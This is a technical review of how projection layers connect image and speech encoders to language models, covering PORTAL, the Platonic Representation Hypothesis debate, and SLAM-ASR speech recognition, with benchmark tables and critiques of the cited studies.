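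But projectors trained on captions don't imitate token embeddings. The output of LLaVA-1.5's projector has an effective dimension of 2.4, lower than that of the patch vectors it started from. The distance between the mean of its output and the mean of the token embeddings is 220 times the length of the latter. With Vicuna, it still works slightly better than PORTAL. So the alignment stage can't be teaching the projector to imitate token embeddings. PORTAL reaches a usable starting point in a different way, and Gröger and colleagues take the contrast as further evidence that many different projectors work.

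The case for directions is also weaker within a single image. PORTAL makes patches from different images point in more varied directions, but it barely changes how much patches from the same image vary. When the model answers a question about one image, it processes only that image's patches.

### Results for seven pairs of models

Gröger and colleagues compared PORTAL with a projector trained on all 558,000 caption pairs and with a random projector, across seven combinations of encoder and language model. All the models then went through the same instruction tuning, which trained the projector and the language model together. The table gives average scores on 16 benchmarks. The last column gives PORTAL's score as a percentage of the trained projector's, for only the four benchmarks on reading text and charts.

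| Language model and encoder | Trained | Random | PORTAL | PORTAL on text and charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B, CLIP | 48.0 | 44.9 | 47.4 | 96.6% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B, SigLIP | 49.0 | 40.5 | 48.7 | 97.6% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, CLIP | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.2 | 103.9% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B, CLIP | 41.6 | 41.5 | 44.2 | 112.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, CLIP | 52.6 | 48.6 | 51.7 | 92.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, CLIP | 37.6 | 37.7 | 39.9 | 121.1% |
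| OLMo 2 1B, CLIP | 43.8 | 40.5 | 42.2 | 92.9% |

PORTAL's overall averages range from 96% to 106% of the trained projector's. These percentages slightly overstate its performance, because the random projector already reaches at least 92% in six of the seven pairs. In the three pairs where PORTAL beats the trained projector, the random projector does about as well as the trained one, so the alignment stage added almost nothing. In the other four pairs, the stage added 3 to 9 points. PORTAL recovered nearly all of that gain for Vicuna with SigLIP, about four fifths for Vicuna with CLIP and for Qwen 2.5 7B, and only half for OLMo 2.

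PORTAL does worse than the trained projector on text, but only with some pairs. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the DocVQA score was 23.0 with the trained projector, 18.9 with PORTAL and 17.6 with the random projector, so PORTAL recovered only about a quarter of the gain from training on captions. Gröger and colleagues suspect that means and spreads can't capture how characters are arranged. Across all seven pairs, PORTAL still averaged 102.4% of the trained projector's score on text and charts, because it made large relative gains with the smallest language models, whose scores were very low to begin with.

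Further tests make it unlikely that these results depend on one particular projector. For LLaMA 3.2 1B, PORTAL did even better with a single matrix than with two layers (44.7 against 44.2). It also matched the trained version of a much more complex connector with 120 million weights. When Gröger and colleagues started from PORTAL and ran a short alignment stage with Vicuna and CLIP, about 4,000 caption pairs were enough to match the projector trained on 558,000, and 10,000 were enough to beat it. This may be the study's most useful result for modalities with little paired data, although they have tested the method only on images.

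### Is the disagreement settled?

Gröger and colleagues say their account resolves the earlier disagreement. In their account, skipping the alignment stage does no harm if the projector already starts in a usable range, and more captions help only until it reaches that range. This fits the differences between encoders that Tong and colleagues found, since DFN-CLIP starts far outside the usable range and CLIP starts close to it.

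Three studies disagree about whether a separate stage of projector training helps, although all of them tested CLIP's encoder with Vicuna 1.5 and LLaVA-1.5's captions. Skipping the stage raised the combined score for Karamcheti and colleagues, but lowered the average by 0.7 points for Tong and colleagues and by 3.1 points for Gröger and colleagues. Their benchmarks and training details differ, and some of the gap may be noise. In the PORTAL paper, the random projector with LLaMA 3.1 8B averaged 50.4 in one comparison and 51.4 in another. Differences of about a point in these studies therefore don't mean much, but noise of that size wouldn't account for PORTAL's larger gains over a random projector, such as the 8 points with SigLIP.

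### When the language model stays frozen

All the scores in the PORTAL table come from language models that had also trained on 665,000 instruction examples, most of them with images. PORTAL removes the captions from the alignment stage, but the full training process still needs a lot of paired data.

PORTAL also can't supply the meaning of an image, because nothing in its calculation indicates which patches show dogs. Even the signs of its directions are arbitrary. In the two-dimensional example, $(0, -1)$ describes the main direction of the token embeddings just as well as $(0, 1)$. Reversing that direction gives a projector whose first layer matches the same means and spreads, but the patch ends up at $(-0.3, -0.3)$ instead of $(-0.3, 0.7)$. With 512 directions there are $2^{512}$ such projectors, and PORTAL has no basis for choosing among them. Only a language model that trains afterward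 can learn to use whichever one it gets, so it would be surprising if PORTAL alone let a frozen model describe pictures.

Merullo and colleagues showed that a trained projector can do this, using a single matrix and a frozen GPT-J. Gröger and colleagues' conclusion that the alignment stage makes only a coarse adjustment therefore applies to models that go on to train the language model, and does not show a limit on what a projector can learn.

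In an older study, *Cross-Modal Projection in Multimodal LLMs Doesn’t Really Project Visual Attributes*, Verma, Choi and colleagues (2024) compared the two situations directly on specialized images. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 to classify leaf diseases, textures, skin diseases and photographs of disasters, training only the projector in one version and the language model as well in the other. They also trained a separate small classifier on the projected tokens to test how much information about the categories the tokens contained. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

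| | Leaf diseases | Textures | Skin diseases | Disasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LLaVA-1.5's answers** | | | | |
| Original model | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Projector fine-tuned | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Both fine-tuned | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| **Separate classifier** | | | | |
| Original model | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| Projector fine-tuned | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
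| Both fine-tuned | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.72 |

Fine-tuning improved LLaVA-1.5's answers every time, but the separate classifier did worse on the projected tokens after fine-tuning than before. Verma and colleagues concluded that the language model identifies the visual attributes, even when fine-tuning updates only the projector.

That conclusion understates the projector's role in the frozen case. Only the projector changed, so it must account for the whole improvement. It can put the encoder's information into a form that the language model uses better, even if that form suits another classifier less well. The classifier also averaged all of an image's projected tokens before classifying it, so it could have missed information in the differences between tokens.

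Still, training the projector alone gave only 24% to 53% of the improvement that came from training both parts. The encoder had supplied the information needed to tell the categories apart, but the language model was using only part of it. When CLIP alone classified leaf diseases by choosing the class name whose text vector was closest to the image's, it scored 0.42, four times as high as the original LLaVA-1.5. A small classifier trained directly on CLIP's image vectors scored 0.70 on leaf diseases, and it scored higher than the fully fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on leaf diseases, textures and skin diseases.

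## Whether image and text representations share a structure

Merullo and colleagues connected an image encoder to a frozen GPT-J through a single matrix, which applies the same rotation and stretching to every vector, and the model could name animals in photographs. Such a matrix can work for concepts missing from its training data only if the image encoder and the language model already arrange concepts in a similar way, with wolves near dogs and far from teapots in both. If the arrangements differ, the projector needs paired training data for each concept.

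### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that models of different modalities come to share the same representational structure as they grow. They reasoned that images and text record the same world, so models that learn more about either should approach the same statistical model of it. They also expected convergence because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and because larger models are more likely to find the best one. Their mathematical argument covers an idealized world in which every observation contains complete information about the event behind it.

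Two models' vectors differ in width and axes, so Huh and colleagues compared neighbors instead of numbers. Take $n$ images with captions. For each pair $i$, let $A_i$ be the $k$ images closest to its image in the vision model, and $B_i$ the $k$ captions closest to its caption in the language model. The score is the average overlap:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|A_i \cap B_i|}{k}$$

Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, scoring each pair of models by the average fraction of an item's ten nearest neighbors that they shared. Identical arrangements would score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.01. Agreement rose with the quality of both the language model and the vision model, but the highest score was 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbors out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether that indicates weak agreement or strong agreement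 obscured by noise. They also warned that two modalities can't converge fully if each contains information the other lacks.

### Broad categories agree and fine detail doesn't

Two models choosing from only a thousand pictures may pick the same neighbor because nothing closer is available. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million. For a photograph of a car, a vision model can then find another car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. The agreement score between DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text, and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models from the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. When the neighborhood was always 1% of the collection, the agreement between images and text held steady. The two models therefore agree on broad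 categories but not on which items within a category are closest to each other.

The trend with scale has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones no longer follow it when their ability is measured with reasoning benchmarks, though it partly continues on two older language tests. For sound recordings, agreement essentially did not increase with better language models, perhaps because the captions were so short.

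Some of the original evidence may have been a measurement artifact. Vectors with many dimensions can score as similar by chance when there are few samples, and searching many layers for the best match raises the score further. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for both effects by shuffling which caption belonged to which image and measuring the similarity that was left. After the correction, most of the convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but the agreement on nearest neighbors remained. Koepke and colleagues point out that the nearest-neighbor test used ten neighbors out of about a thousand samples, which is again the coarse 1% setting.

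### When a linear map exists

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that the gap comes from the data and that scale won't close it. They represent a concept such as "king" in a vision model by averaging the vectors of many pictures of kings. Suppose concept $i$ has the vector $v_i$ in one model and $w_i$ in another. A linear map that takes every $v_i$ to its $w_i$ exists if and only if, for all choices of numbers $a_i$,

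$$\sum_i a_i v_i = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sum_i a_i w_i = 0$$

In other words, every linear relation among the source vectors must also hold among the target vectors. If zebra equals horse plus stripes in the source model, the same must be true in the target model. Analogies such as "king minus man equals queen minus woman" are a special case of these relations.

Sharing some analogies is not enough, as a small example from the paper shows:

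| Concept | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (1, 1) |
| B | 2 | (2, 1) |
| C | 3 | (3, 2) |
| D | 4 | (4, 2) |

In both models, B minus A equals D minus C, but no linear map takes the points in the first model to those in the second. D is four times A in the first model, so a linear map would have to put D at (4, 4) in the second, but D is at (4, 2). The second coordinate might represent something like the lighting in a photograph, which the first model leaves out.

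Dropping the second number is a linear map in the opposite direction. It turns (4, 2) into 4 and also works for the other three concepts. If the second model is the vision model, this map goes from images to text, as LLaVA's projector does.

### Similarities between photographs and between captions

A stricter condition is that any two concepts are equally similar in both models, so a rotation is enough to map one model's representations onto the other's. Gideoni and colleagues tested this on pairs of captioned photographs from COCO. For each pair, they computed the cosine similarity of the photographs with an image encoder and of the captions with a text encoder, then measured the typical difference between the two similarities over many pairs. The table gives these differences as multiples of 0.05, the difference between two text encoders.

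| Encoders compared | Relative difference |
|---|---|
| Two text encoders | 1.0 |
| Two sizes of DINOv3 | 1.3 |
| DINOv3 and a text encoder | 3.3 |
| CLIP's image and text encoders | 2.9 |
| DINOv3 and CLIP's image encoder | 10.9 |
| A text encoder and CLIP's text encoder | 11.2 |

Gideoni and colleagues emphasize that the difference is about three times as large across modalities as within one. For example, two pictures of small birds on branches had nearly identical captions (similarity 0.97) but an image similarity of -0.06.

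The last two rows weaken this conclusion. DINOv3 and CLIP's image encoder both process images, yet they differ from each other three times as much as DINOv3 differs from a text encoder. The low numbers at the top come from pairs of closely related models (two sizes of DINOv3 and two sizes of the text encoder MiniLM). So the measure depends heavily on how an encoder was trained, not only on its modality. CLIP's loss compares images with captions but never compares two images directly, so it does little to constrain the similarity between images.

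CLIP's loss also permits a modality gap, in which image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of their shared space. Adding the same amount to every image-caption similarity leaves the loss unchanged, because a true pair only has to be more similar than the false ones. According to Gideoni and colleagues' review of earlier work, Liang, Zhang and colleagues described the gap in 2022 and attributed it to initialization and optimization, while Schrodi and colleagues argued in 2025 that it arises because images and captions contain different information. A projector can easily remove a constant gap by adding one fixed vector.

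### Different similarities don't prove lost information

Gideoni and colleagues extend their conclusion to nonlinear projectors because, as they correctly note, no projector can recover lost information. But a difference in similarities doesn't show that information was lost, since a reversible change can also alter similarities. For example, the vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ have a cosine similarity of 0. Tripling the first number in each gives $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, which have a similarity of 0.8, and dividing that number by three restores the original vectors.

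*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) shows that, under idealized conditions, next-token training determines a language model's vectors only up to an invertible linear map. Two equally good models can therefore contain the same information but have different similarities between their vectors for the same inputs.

The direction of the mapping also matters here. Gideoni and colleagues illustrate lost information with a plain green picture captioned "green". The caption doesn't convey the shade, so no one can recover the picture from it, but LLaVA only has to get from the picture to the word.

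Koepke and colleagues tested whether image and text representations differ because captions leave out detail. They used Gemini to write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Agreement between the text and image representations rose until the captions reached 100 to 250 words, then levelled off well below the agreement between two image encoders. They concluded that image and language models both represent fine detail consistently but organize it differently. Even long captions omit details, so missing information may still explain part of the gap, but with enough paired data a projector could learn to map one organization to the other.

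### Analogies in words and pictures

Gideoni and colleagues built a dataset called VisLingA to test analogies. They took 15,455 word analogies covering 746 concepts and downloaded about five to ten pictures of each concept. For an analogy such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK", they computed France minus Paris plus London and checked whether the UK was among the ten nearest concepts. Every text model succeeded more than 75% of the time, and every vision model less than 45%.

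The choice of concepts explains part of this difference. The analogies come from a test designed for word vectors, and the concepts include "unreasonable", "smartest" and many countries and cities. All five sample pictures of Oman in the paper are credited to the chief of the US National Guard Bureau, and an average of such pictures represents a country poorly.

The result also concerns maps from text to images, whereas projection layers map images to text. An analogy that holds for words but fails for pictures rules out an exact linear map from text to images. To rule out one from images to text, Gideoni and colleagues would need relations that hold among pictures but fail among words.

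An exact map from images to text probably exists for some of these encoders. The standard DINOv2 encoder outputs vectors of width 768, so up to 768 of them can be linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. If the 746 concept vectors are independent, they automatically meet the condition above, and a matrix can map them to any targets, even the right words in shuffled order. Such a matrix would be only a lookup table, so the important test is whether a map fitted on some concepts also works for others.

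*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the direction from one concept to another, such as from "cat" to "dog", is the same in different models. Shang and colleagues standardized each model's vectors, fitted one rotation per pair of models on part of the data, and compared the directions on the rest. The average cosine was 0.91 between two language models, 0.73 between two vision models and 0.49 between a vision and a language model. It was near zero for untrained models. They consider this evidence of a shared model of reality. However, the concepts were ImageNet categories, which are easier to picture than, for example, countries, and a cosine of 0.49 is an angle of about 61 degrees, so vision and language models share the structure only in part.

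### Leaving a concept out of the paired data

In their most informative experiment, Gideoni and colleagues removed five concepts from the projector's training data. They trained a linear layer between a frozen image classifier and a frozen GPT-2 on COCO captions, leaving out every example that mentioned or appeared to show a zebra, banana, pizza, umbrella or toothbrush. The classifier could recognize all five, and GPT-2 knew them too.

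They repeated the test on LLaVA-1.5 with 15 concepts, leaving out five at a time. Because CLIP had already learned from captions, they replaced it with an encoder trained only on ImageNet's category labels. They trained the language model with LoRA in the second stage. The table shows how often each model named the concept in about 100 test images per concept.

| | Concepts left out | Full data |
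|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, linear projector | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, label-trained encoder | 21.5% | 87.3% |

The 21.5% may be too high, because some examples could have slipped through the filter. About 20 examples that spelled toothbrush as "tooth brush" considerably raised the score for that concept until the researchers removed them. A stricter image filter roughly halved the accuracy, but it may also have removed similar pictures that would have helped.

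More complex projectors didn't solve the problem. With GPT-2, a small nonlinear network reached 2.0% on the missing concepts and an attention layer reached 2.2%. But the linear projector reached 84% with the full data and the same frozen encoder. The encoder's vectors therefore contained the necessary information, but without the full data the projector had not learned to use it.

LLaVA's mistakes show that the projected tokens carried over some of the image's content. It described a zebra as a "black and white striped giraffe", a pizza as a large round pie with a crust, and an umbrella as a colorful kite. In the zebra's case, the tokens conveyed the stripes and the general kind of animal, but not enough to produce the right word.

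Studies that accept near misses report better results. In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023) mapped image vectors into a language model's vector space. With the best pair of models, the right word was among the 100 nearest to the mapped vector for about 64% of concepts, compared with under 1% for the baselines. It was among the ten nearest for at most about 20% of concepts.

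Murphy and Brostow (2026) found a similar pattern in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. For each word, they calculated the direction in a language model's internal vectors that most raises the probability that the model produces that word. They did the same for the categories of image classifiers trained without text. They then fitted one rotation between the two sets on nearly 600 category names and tested it on 120 others. Adding a word's rotated vector to the image patches raised the matching category's score for all 437 pairs of models, but the increase was only 23% of that produced by the classifier's own vector. About two thirds of the increase also appeared in the scores of closely related categories.

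The method did not work for DINOv2, which has no categories to predict. Murphy and Brostow concluded that this kind of agreement requires training toward meaningful outputs. That fits Merullo and colleagues' finding that training an image encoder with category labels made it much easier to connect to a language model.

### Can training produce the agreement?

Balestriero and LeCun argue that image and text representations do converge, but consider scale an inefficient way to get there. Next-token prediction teaches a model which words follow each other in a document, so its vectors reflect the author's style as well as the content. Balestriero and LeCun instead trained text encoders to give similar vectors to different descriptions of the same image. One such encoder, with 109 million weights, scored 0.184 against DINOv2 on Huh and colleagues' test, while the language model Qwen2.5, with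 72 billion weights, scored 0.154.

The encoder depended on images even though it never received one. The descriptions had to be grouped by picture, and a captioning model built on LLaVA wrote two of the three descriptions for each picture. For most other modalities, data of this kind would be as hard to obtain as ordinary paired data.

Balestriero and LeCun also proved that separately trained image and text encoders learn the same vectors up to a rotation if both train on pairs of observations related in the same way. The theorem assumes that every observation fully determines the scene and that the best solution is unique apart from rotation. Li (2026) objects in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* that captions show only part of a scene, so the theorem doesn't apply to the experiments. Li adds that if both observations in each training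 pair show exactly the same scene, many unrelated solutions are usually equally good. Li accepts the experiments as evidence about which training pairs work better, but not as evidence that the encoders learn the same vectors up to a rotation.

Even where the theorem holds, finding the rotation requires some paired data or more detailed statistics. Balestriero and LeCun prove that means and spreads aren't enough to identify it, which is also why PORTAL can't determine the signs of its directions. With paired data, they used a single linear map to connect frozen DINOv2 and DINOv3 encoders to a language model fine-tuned only on text. The system had a CIDEr score of 83.8 on COCO captions.

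### Does poor agreement cause known failures?

Gideoni and colleagues also suspect that poor agreement causes familiar errors, such as saying that a three-legged chicken in a picture has two legs. They trained 37 versions of LLaVA that differed only in the image encoder and measured each encoder's agreement with the language model by shared neighbors. Versions with higher agreement tended to do better on four benchmarks of such errors (Winoground, VLMBias, VLMBlind and MMVP). The correlation was close to zero on two benchmarks that mainly require reasoning.

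This is weak evidence that better agreement with text reduces the errors, and Gideoni and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown it does. Of the 37 encoders, 26 were fine-tuned versions of standard ones, including detectors of watermarks, deepfakes and closed eyes. Such narrow training could plausibly reduce both an encoder's agreement with text and its general quality. The lack of correlation on the two reasoning benchmarks is meant to rule out that explanation, but the benchmarks would also show no correlation if they were too hard for every version.

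### Why LLaVA works with partial agreement

LLaVA doesn't need its image encoder and language model to share a complete structure. Its training data covers most everyday objects, and the projector can learn those directly even if the two models arrange them differently. After training on the full data, Gideoni and colleagues' version with a label-trained encoder recognized 87.3% of the test objects, compared with 95.3% for the version with CLIP's encoder.

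Gideoni and colleagues do not report a test that removed the concepts from LLaVA's own training data but kept CLIP's encoder, so it is unclear how far CLIP's earlier training on captions would make up for the missing examples.

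## Speech recognition with only the projector trained

LLaVA's results come from training the projector and the language model together, but a speech projector can do well with both the speech encoder and the language model frozen. *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for LLM with Strong ASR Capacity* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes SLAM-ASR, a speech recognizer built this way. Speech suits the method because a transcript consists of the speaker's words in their original order, so the language model has to copy its input into text. A photograph has no sequence of words to copy.

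### From a recording to a transcript

A speech encoder outputs vectors at a steady rate, 50 per second in SLAM-ASR. This makes the input long, and neighboring vectors differ little because most words last several tenths of a second. SLAM-ASR therefore joins each group of five consecutive vectors end to end into one vector five times as wide. Unlike Gemma 3's averaging of image patches, this fixed downsampling discards nothing, so the projector can learn what to keep.

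The projector is a two-layer network with the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, between the layers. With an encoder of width 1,280 and Vicuna as the language model, a ten-second clip goes through these stages:

| Stage | Output for ten seconds |
|---|---|
| Recording at 16,000 measurements per second | 160,000 numbers |
| Encoder | 500 vectors of width 1,280 |
| Downsampling | 100 vectors of width 6,400 |
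| Projector's first layer | 100 vectors of width 2,048 |
| Projector's second layer | 100 projected tokens of width 4,096 |

The projector has about 21.5 million weights, about the same number as LLaVA-1.5's. At 150 words a minute, ten seconds of speech contains 25 words, so each word gets about four projected tokens.

As in LLaVA, the projected tokens go into a chat transcript, here with the instruction "Transcribe speech to text". The system depends heavily on the instruction staying fixed. When Ma and colleagues picked the instruction at random from a set of ten in both training and testing, the error rate more than doubled. *Reducing Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-based Speech Recognition Through Learnable Projection* (2026) addresses this with a second small trained network that adjusts the instruction's vectors.

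### Which encoders and language models work

The usual measure of a recognizer is the word error rate. If a transcript has $S$ substituted, $D$ deleted and $I$ inserted words, and the correct text has $N$ words, then

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

The word error rate can exceed 100% if the system inserts many words. Ma and colleagues trained and tested on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings with 960 hours for training and two test sets, "clean" and the harder "other". Training took four hours on four graphics processors. The table shows word error rates for Vicuna with various encoders.

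| Encoder | Trained on | Clean | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (energy in 80 frequency bands) | – | 68.95% | 99.37% |
| Whisper-large | Transcribed speech | 2.58% | 6.47% |
| WavLM Large | Speech only | 2.37% | 4.90% |
| HuBERT X-Large | Speech only | 4.29% | 6.66% |
| HuBERT X-Large, fine-tuned | Speech, then LibriSpeech transcripts | 1.94% | 3.81% |

The best version matched the strongest dedicated recognizers trained on the same recordings. Zipformer, with an additional language model for audiobook text, had error rates of 1.9% and 3.9%.

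WavLM, which was trained without text, did better than Whisper. The opposite happened with images, where BEIT, the encoder trained without language, did worst. Speech is made of words, so an encoder that learns to fill in missing stretches of sound probably has to learn the units that make up words, whereas nothing in a photograph corresponds to a noun in that way.

Fine-tuning HuBERT X-Large on transcripts still more than halved the error rate on the clean set. The headline result of 1.94% comes from a system whose encoder had already learned to transcribe these audiobooks. Ma and colleagues don't report how well that encoder does without Vicuna, so it is hard to tell how much the language model adds.

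With Whisper-large as the encoder, the error rate on the clean set was 4.39% for TinyLLaMA (1.1 billion weights), 3.01% for LLaMA-2 (7 billion) and 2.58% for Vicuna. LLaMA-2's chat version did better than the original, but TinyLLaMA's did worse with the Whisper-medium encoder (5.01% against 4.65%), which contradicts Ma and colleagues' conclusion that chat models do better at any size. Familiarity with the text doesn't explain Vicuna's advantage, since LLaMA-2 was better at predicting the transcripts as plain text.

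### The sudden onset of recognition

The ability to recognize speech appeared abruptly during training. With Whisper's encoder and TinyLLaMA's chat version, next-token accuracy rose quickly to about 40%, leveled off, and then jumped. When Ma and colleagues froze the encoder, the jump came within about 1,000 updates. When they trained the encoder as well, it took 25,000 updates, and the final error rate on the clean set was 12.79% instead of 4.33%. The jump came earlier with better encoders and later with larger language models, though the larger models ended up more accurate.

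Ma and colleagues describe this as an emergent capability, but there may be a simpler explanation. During training, the language model predicts each token from the correct earlier ones, so it can predict many tokens correctly from the text alone. The plateau would then be the highest accuracy it can reach this way, and the jump would occur when the projected tokens became good enough to copy.

### Other recordings, noise and slow speech

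Audiobooks are easy to transcribe. *Performance Evaluation of SLAM-ASR* (Kumar, Thorbecke and colleagues, 2024) tested the system on telephone calls between acquaintances (CallHome), calls to contact centers, and short recordings by volunteers (CommonVoice). The tests used WavLM Large and Vicuna.

Their baseline used the same encoder without a language model. It added a single linear layer on top and was trained by connectionist temporal classification (CTC). The added layer assigns a character or a blank to every encoder vector. Merging repeated characters and then dropping the blanks turns "cc–aaa–t" into "cat".

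| Training data | Test data | CTC baseline | SLAM-ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | LibriSpeech | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| LibriSpeech | CommonVoice | 26.2% | 51.5% |
| LibriSpeech | Contact centers | 31.8% | 69.7% |
| LibriSpeech | CallHome | 38.5% | over 100% |
| Contact centers | Contact centers | 17.0% | 13.8% |
| Contact centers | LibriSpeech | 17.1% | 60.4% |
| CallHome | CallHome | 25.9% | 35.5% |
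| CallHome | LibriSpeech | 15.9% | 61.8% |

SLAM-ASR was competitive on the kind of recording it had trained on, except for the noisy CallHome calls, which had only 12.5 hours of training data. It was far worse than the baseline on every other kind. The error rates above 100% came mostly from inserted words, because Vicuna kept producing text no one had said. A CTC layer can't keep adding text like this because its output can never be longer than its input.

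Small changes to the LibriSpeech recordings also reduced SLAM-ASR's accuracy. At half speed, its error rate rose to nearly 12%, while the baseline's changed much less. Slowing a clip down doubles the number of projected tokens per word from about four to eight, a rate that was rare or absent in the training of the projector and Vicuna. Speeding clips up affected both systems about equally. Background voices at a hundredth of the power of the speech substantially degraded SLAM-ASR but hardly affected the baseline.

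Adapting the language model, Vicuna, with LoRA helped. The version trained on contact-center calls improved from 13.8% to 11.6% on such calls and from 60.4% to 22.5% on LibriSpeech, where it was still worse than the baseline's 17.1%.

Kumar and colleagues also looked up the vocabulary entry closest to each projected token. With LoRA, these entries formed a stuttering version of the transcript, but without it they were gibberish that mixed fragments of several scripts. The gibberish made them doubt that the projector had learned a real correspondence between speech and text. However, distance from the vocabulary is a poor test of this, because LLaVA-1.5's projected tokens also lie far from the token embeddings and work well.

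### How a frozen language model copies speech

*Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (Fedorchenko and Alumäe, 2026) examined the internals of the language model instead. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which separately calculate how much each position takes in from earlier ones. Some of them are induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" appears again, an induction head attends to the token that followed the first "Ada" and makes "Lovelace" more likely to come next. Language models develop these heads during training on ordinary text.

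Transcription could use the same mechanism, with the projected tokens as the first occurrence and the transcript as the repetition. If the recording contains "the cat sat" and the model has just written "cat", an induction head would attend to the projected tokens that come after those for "cat" and raise the probability of "sat".

To identify induction heads, Fedorchenko and Alumäe gave each language model $N = 50$ random vocabulary tokens followed by the same 50 again, and scored every head by

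$$\text{PM} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} a_{N+i,\,i+1}$$

Here $a_{t,j}$ is the share of attention that position $t$ gives to position $j$. The test uses random tokens rather than speech. The $i$-th token appears for the second time at position $N+i$, and position $i+1$ holds the token that followed it the first time. A perfect induction head would score 1.

They then trained SLAM-ASR projectors for three language models on 100 hours of LibriSpeech, using a Whisper encoder. In each model they blocked the ten highest-scoring heads from attending to the projected tokens but left their attention to the text intact. For comparison, they did the same to ten random heads from the same layers. The ranges cover three training runs.

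| Language model | Nothing blocked | Ten induction heads blocked | Ten random heads blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.3–3.6% | 7.1–8.3% | 3.3–3.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.8–4.0% | 23.2–53.5% | 4.0–4.2% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 3.0–3.4% | 3.9–5.5% | 3.1–3.4% |

Attention heads that copy random text therefore also help to transcribe speech. This may explain why such a small projector is enough, since it only has to produce vectors that the language model's existing copying heads can match.

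Recognition is less concentrated in these induction heads than Fedorchenko and Alumäe conclude. With all ten blocked, Llama still got more than nine words in ten right. Of the 3% of heads that mattered most for transcription when blocked one at a time, only 33% to 40% were top-scoring induction heads. Blocking ten heads had a large effect on Gemma partly because it has fewer heads, so ten are about 5% of its total but under 2% in the other two models.

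The results of blocking a head can also be misleading. In Llama, blocking one particular head raised the error rate to between 45% and 56%, but blocking it together with a second head in the same layer left the rate at 3.8% to 7.2%. The two heads read the same information and write it out with roughly opposite signs, so their outputs cancel when both attend to the same irrelevant positions. Blocking only one head removes this cancellation. Some of the damage from blocking induction heads might have a similar cause.

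Strengthening the induction heads made the system slightly more robust. Multiplying the output of the top 3% of these heads by 1.5 lowered Llama's average error rate on noisy recordings from 41.9% to 39.9% and Ministral's from 39.6% to 38.5%, but didn't help Gemma.

### Layers the task can do without

If transcription is mostly copying, it shouldn't need a whole language model. Moumen, Sun and Woodland (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs* by removing layers from six language models connected to WavLM by trained projectors. For each block of consecutive layers, they measured the angle between the model's internal vectors before and after the block. They removed the block that changed the vectors' direction least, then briefly retrained the projector and added LoRA to the layer after the removed block.

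They accepted up to a quarter more errors. Within that limit, Qwen2.5-7B could lose 29% of its layers, which raised its error rate on clean LibriSpeech from 2.01% to 2.36%. Llama 3.1 8B could lose 44%, but the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, could lose only 6%. Retraining the projector was essential. When they adapted only the layer after the removed ones, Qwen2.5-7B's error rate rose to 5.93%.

The removable layers were mostly in the deeper part of the models, though not at the very end, and were nearly the same for speech and text. The similar angles are weak evidence that the model processes both alike, because Moumen and colleagues measured them at the last position, which holds text in either case. The removal test is stronger evidence, because choosing the layers from text alone gave almost identical error rates on speech. The same layers could also be removed for speech translation,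 where word order often changes, so the spare capacity isn't specific to copying.

### Compared with dedicated recognizers in 2026

Recognizers built on language models are now about as accurate as the best dedicated ones. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Open ASR Leaderboard*, maintain a public comparison on several collections of English speech. These were some of its results in March 2026:

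| System | Output part | Average WER | Seconds of audio processed per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | Dedicated transformer | 5.42% | 525 |
| IBM Granite Speech 4.0 1B | Language model | 5.52% | 280 |
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | Language model | 5.63% | 418 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | Dedicated transducer | 6.05% | 3,390 |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | Dedicated transformer | 7.44% | 146 |

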